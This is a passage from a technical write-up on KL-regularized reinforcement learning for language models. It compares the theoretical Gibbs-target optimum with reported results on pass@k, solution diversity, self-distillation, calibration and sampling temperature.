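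The target doesn't cover steerability, so the loss of steerability is a separate issue. The reward and the KL penalty applied only to the training questions, and the penalty compared only the relative probabilities of the two listed answers. At $\beta=0.1$, the total probability of the two answer letters fell to 0.13 on average, compared with more than 0.9 in the base model, and the objective did not penalize this. A policy could match its target on every training question and still ignore instructions it had never seen in training.

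### Fixing the share of each view

Dierking and colleagues then changed the objective to let developers choose how often each view appears. Let $p(s)$ be the share of the policy's responses to a prompt that express view $s$, and let $q(s)$ be the desired share. They maximize the usual penalized objective while keeping $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ below a chosen limit. By the optimality-gap identity, the solution is the policy within that limit that has the lowest reverse KL to the ordinary RLHF optimum $\pi^*$.

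An equivalent objective subtracts $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of this second penalty. If $p^*(s)$ is the share of view $s$ under $\pi^*$, the solution is

$$\pi(y)=\pi^*(y)\,\frac{p(s)}{p^*(s)},\qquad p(s)\ \propto\ p^*(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}\;q(s)^{\gamma/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

for every response $y$ that expresses view $s$. The correction changes the share of each view and leaves the proportions of responses within a view as they were at the RLHF optimum.

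Suppose the first response in the three-response example expresses one view and the other two express another. At $\beta=1$, the Gibbs target gives the views shares of 0.179 and 0.821. If the developer wants equal shares and sets $\gamma=1$, the optimum is (0.318, 0.243, 0.439). Enforcing equal shares exactly gives (0.5, 0.178, 0.322) and lowers the original objective by 0.266. As $\beta$ falls to zero with $\gamma$ held at 1, the second penalty keeps the first view at 12% of the probability, whereas under ordinary RLHF that view would disappear.

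To apply this in training, Dierking and colleagues used one language model to decide which prompts involve a value and another to rate each response on the seven-point scale. They pooled the ratings across prompts before comparing their distribution with the target, because a separate estimate for each prompt would need many samples. The pooled comparison is looser, since a model can match the target by answering each question one-sidedly, as long as it favors different sides on different questions.

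Two trial runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rewarded one side of one value and set target shares for another value. The rewarded side's default probability rose from 43% to 97% in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. The KL divergence from the target shares fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67, respectively. The trials don't test whether proportions within each view stayed at the RLHF optimum. They also used the $k_3$ penalty in the loss, which gives a different optimum from the one in the theorem.

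### Pass@k below the base model

Much of the debate about reasoning models concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared base models with versions trained on right-or-wrong rewards, across several model families, sizes and algorithms. It concluded that the base models could already produce all the reasoning paths of the trained models, and that after training the models could no longer solve some problems they could solve before.

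In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO on the MATH problems and measured their average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks. It rose from 63.5% to 65.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 68.4% to 69.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but fell from 59.7% to 46.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored lower on every benchmark.

These results don't measure the variety of a model's solutions. If a model solves a problem with probability $a$, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-a)^k$, which depends only on $a$. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, while average pass@64 falls from 86% to 53% because the trained model solves the hard problem less often.

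A Gibbs target for right-or-wrong rewards can't cause such a fall. It makes every correct response to a prompt more likely by the same factor, as *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also shows, so pass@k can only rise at every $k$. If pass@k on the training problems falls below the reference model's, the policy does not match the target for any $\beta$. On new problems, poor generalization could also explain a fall, but that is less likely for the Llama model's drop from 89.5% to 77.3% on MATH-500, whose problems come from the same collection as the training problems.

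A model at the Gibbs target can reliably solve problems that the base model almost never solves. If the base model solves a problem once in a million tries, a model at the target with $\beta=0.05$ solves it 99.8% of the time. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) argues that the target only reweights the base model's responses and so can't add solutions that the base model lacks. But a language model gives every response some probability, so failing to find a solution in 64 or 1,000 tries doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

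*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a reply to Yue and colleagues, proposes that a model's capacity has grown if it can solve problems that it previously could not solve in the same number of tries. It attributes the usual limit on capacity to training, because a problem with no correct sample provides nothing to reinforce. Growth by this standard would be compatible with the Gibbs target, so it would not show whether training had reached that target.

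*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined problems that the base model solves in one to four of eight tries and the trained model solves more often. Readers compared a correct solution from the trained model with a wrong one from the base model, identified the decisive step, and searched the base model's other samples for it. In all 26 usable cases, the base model's wrong attempts already contained the step. In 17 cases they did not carry it through, and in the other 9 they used it correctly but failed elsewhere. The gain was in reliability. Reweighting by a Gibbs target would produce this gain, but so would many other ways of making correct solutions more common.

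*The Choice of Divergence* (Long Li and colleagues, 2025) found lower pass@k both with and without a reverse-KL penalty, and it proposes a different penalty as a remedy. But with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum under either direction of the KL penalty raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so neither optimum would lower pass@k. If changing the direction of the penalty restores pass@k, it must do so by changing how training proceeds or generalizes.

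### Do equally rewarded answers keep their odds?

A sharper test compares answers with equal rewards, because their odds relative to each other must be the same at the optimum as under the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to running this test on language models. Its benchmark, ModeBench, has tasks such as colouring a graph, planning a meal and writing a short Python function. Each problem has several correct solutions, and a program checks each answer and identifies which solution it is.

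One measure of diversity is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. If $q_c$ is the share of correct answers that use solution $c$, this probability is $1-\sum_c q_c^2$. Two solutions with odds of 4:1 score 0.32, and if training raises the odds to 30:1, the score falls to 0.06. A policy at its Gibbs target would have the same score as the reference. If the score changes, some odds must have changed, but odds can also change without affecting the score.

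d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on five kinds of task with GRPO, Dr. GRPO and a related method called MaxRL. The score on new problems fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model went from solving 73 of 128 problems in more than one way to as few as 22. The training settings they list include no KL penalty, so these runs had no particular Gibbs target to reach, but the results count against the idea that such training ends near one anyway.

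In another experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a KL penalty towards the initial model at a range of strengths, and found that stronger penalties preserved more diversity but lowered pass@8. If every run had reached its target, diversity would have matched the reference model's at every strength. The dependence of diversity on the penalty strength $\beta$ is some of the best evidence from language models that training with a weak penalty misses its target.

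This test is inconclusive for two reasons. First, the problems were new to the models, so a policy could match the target on its training problems and still lose variety elsewhere. Second, the score averages only over problems with at least two correct answers, and that set can change as accuracy does. A direct test would use training problems and compare the same pairs of solutions before and after training.

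The policy class doesn't seem to have forced the collapse. d'Aliberti and colleagues also stored one example of each correct solution the model found and kept training on all of them equally. Across five tasks and three models, this raised both average accuracy and average diversity, so the same networks could represent policies better on both measures. This method aims to give the stored solutions equal probability, so it moves the policy toward a distribution other than the Gibbs target.

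Park and colleagues took correct answers to competition problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after GRPO and calculated each answer's probability under the base model. After training, the correct answers were concentrated among those to which the base model already gave high probability. At the KL-regularized optimum, the distribution of correct answers to each problem would not change. However, their plot pools problems, so it would also shift if the trained model solved a different mix of them.

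The softmax effect would produce this shift. In an idealized model of training, *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) finds instead that GRPO preserves the odds between correct answers, apart from random drift caused by small batches. Drift alone would not favour the base model's likelier answers on average. Wrong answers also have equal rewards, so the target would keep their proportions. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* predicts instead that training evens out their probabilities, because it penalizes common errors most.

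### Self-distillation has a different optimum

In self-distillation, the same model acts as teacher and student. The teacher sees a correct solution to the problem, and the student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities without seeing it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation* proves that even a perfectly trained student need not keep the odds between equally correct answers. With the teacher fixed at the reference model and an added KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimum satisfies

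$$\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\,e^{\Delta/(1+\beta)}$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how much more, on average, the demonstrations raise the log probability of $y_1$ than that of $y_2$. Common solutions tend to gain more because the demonstrations are usually common solutions. If one solution starts out four times as likely as another and the demonstrations double those odds, the optimum has odds of 8:1 with no penalty and 5.7:1 at $\beta=1$.

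The paper compared the method with GRPO on science questions in four subjects, using one demonstration per teacher. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Method | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* attributes the self-distilled models' lower pass@16 to lost variety, which can occur even at the optimum according to the formula. The proof doesn't fully cover these runs because the teacher changed along with the student. The comparison also omits the untrained models, so we can't tell from it whether GRPO preserved their odds. The self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models on these questions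 but lower pass@16, so token entropy is a poor substitute for measuring whether answers differ in substance.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right 70% of the time. Training on right-or-wrong rewards encourages overconfidence. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "yes" 70% of the time. Ordinary supervised training teaches the model to say "yes" 70% of the time, whereas GRPO pushes that probability toward 100%, because always giving the more likely answer maximizes accuracy.

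With a KL penalty, we can calculate how overconfident the optimal policy should be. Suppose a calibrated reference model gives "yes" a probability of $p$ on a group of questions that it can't tell apart. The expected reward is $p$ for "yes" and $1-p$ for "no", so the target probability $c$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

For $p=0.7$, the formula gives the answer a probability of 78% at $\beta=1$ and 99% at $\beta=0.1$, although the answer is still right only 70% of the time. Worse calibration after training is therefore not evidence that the policy missed the optimum. The amount of overconfidence could be informative, because a policy that is much more or less overconfident than the formula predicts is not at the optimum. Testing this requires knowing the reference model and $\beta$, and the reward must depend only on correctness.

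### Released models and sampling temperature

d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested seven leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On the first three difficulty levels, the models were right 99.1% of the time, but two correct answers to the same problem were different solutions only 23% of the time. The most varied of the models with fewer than 2 billion parameters reached 57%, though it answered only 27% of its prompts correctly. More sampling helped little. In 512 tries at each Python problem, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four solutions on average, out of several hundred.

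The outputs of these models are clearly concentrated, but the figures are not enough to determine whether training reached an optimum. The small models were not the reference policies used in training, and nobody has published the probabilities that the actual reference policies assigned to these solutions. Each model may also have gone through several stages with different rewards and references, in which case no single Gibbs target describes the final policy. If the last stage had no KL penalty, its objective had no unique optimum to compare the final policy with.

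Sampling temperature can make even a perfectly trained model appear to have collapsed. Temperatures below 1 make likely tokens likelier, and Park and colleagues used 0.6 in their benchmark tests. In the version of the three-response example where the first response is A and the others are B followed by C or D, suppose only the first two are correct. The filtered model keeps the reference's odds of 1.67 between these two responses. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 changes the odds to 1.51 for the reference and 2.34 for the filtered model, because temperature acts on each token separately and the two models assign different probabilities to the individual tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 1 avoids this error, as does calculating the probabilities that both models assign to the same already written responses.
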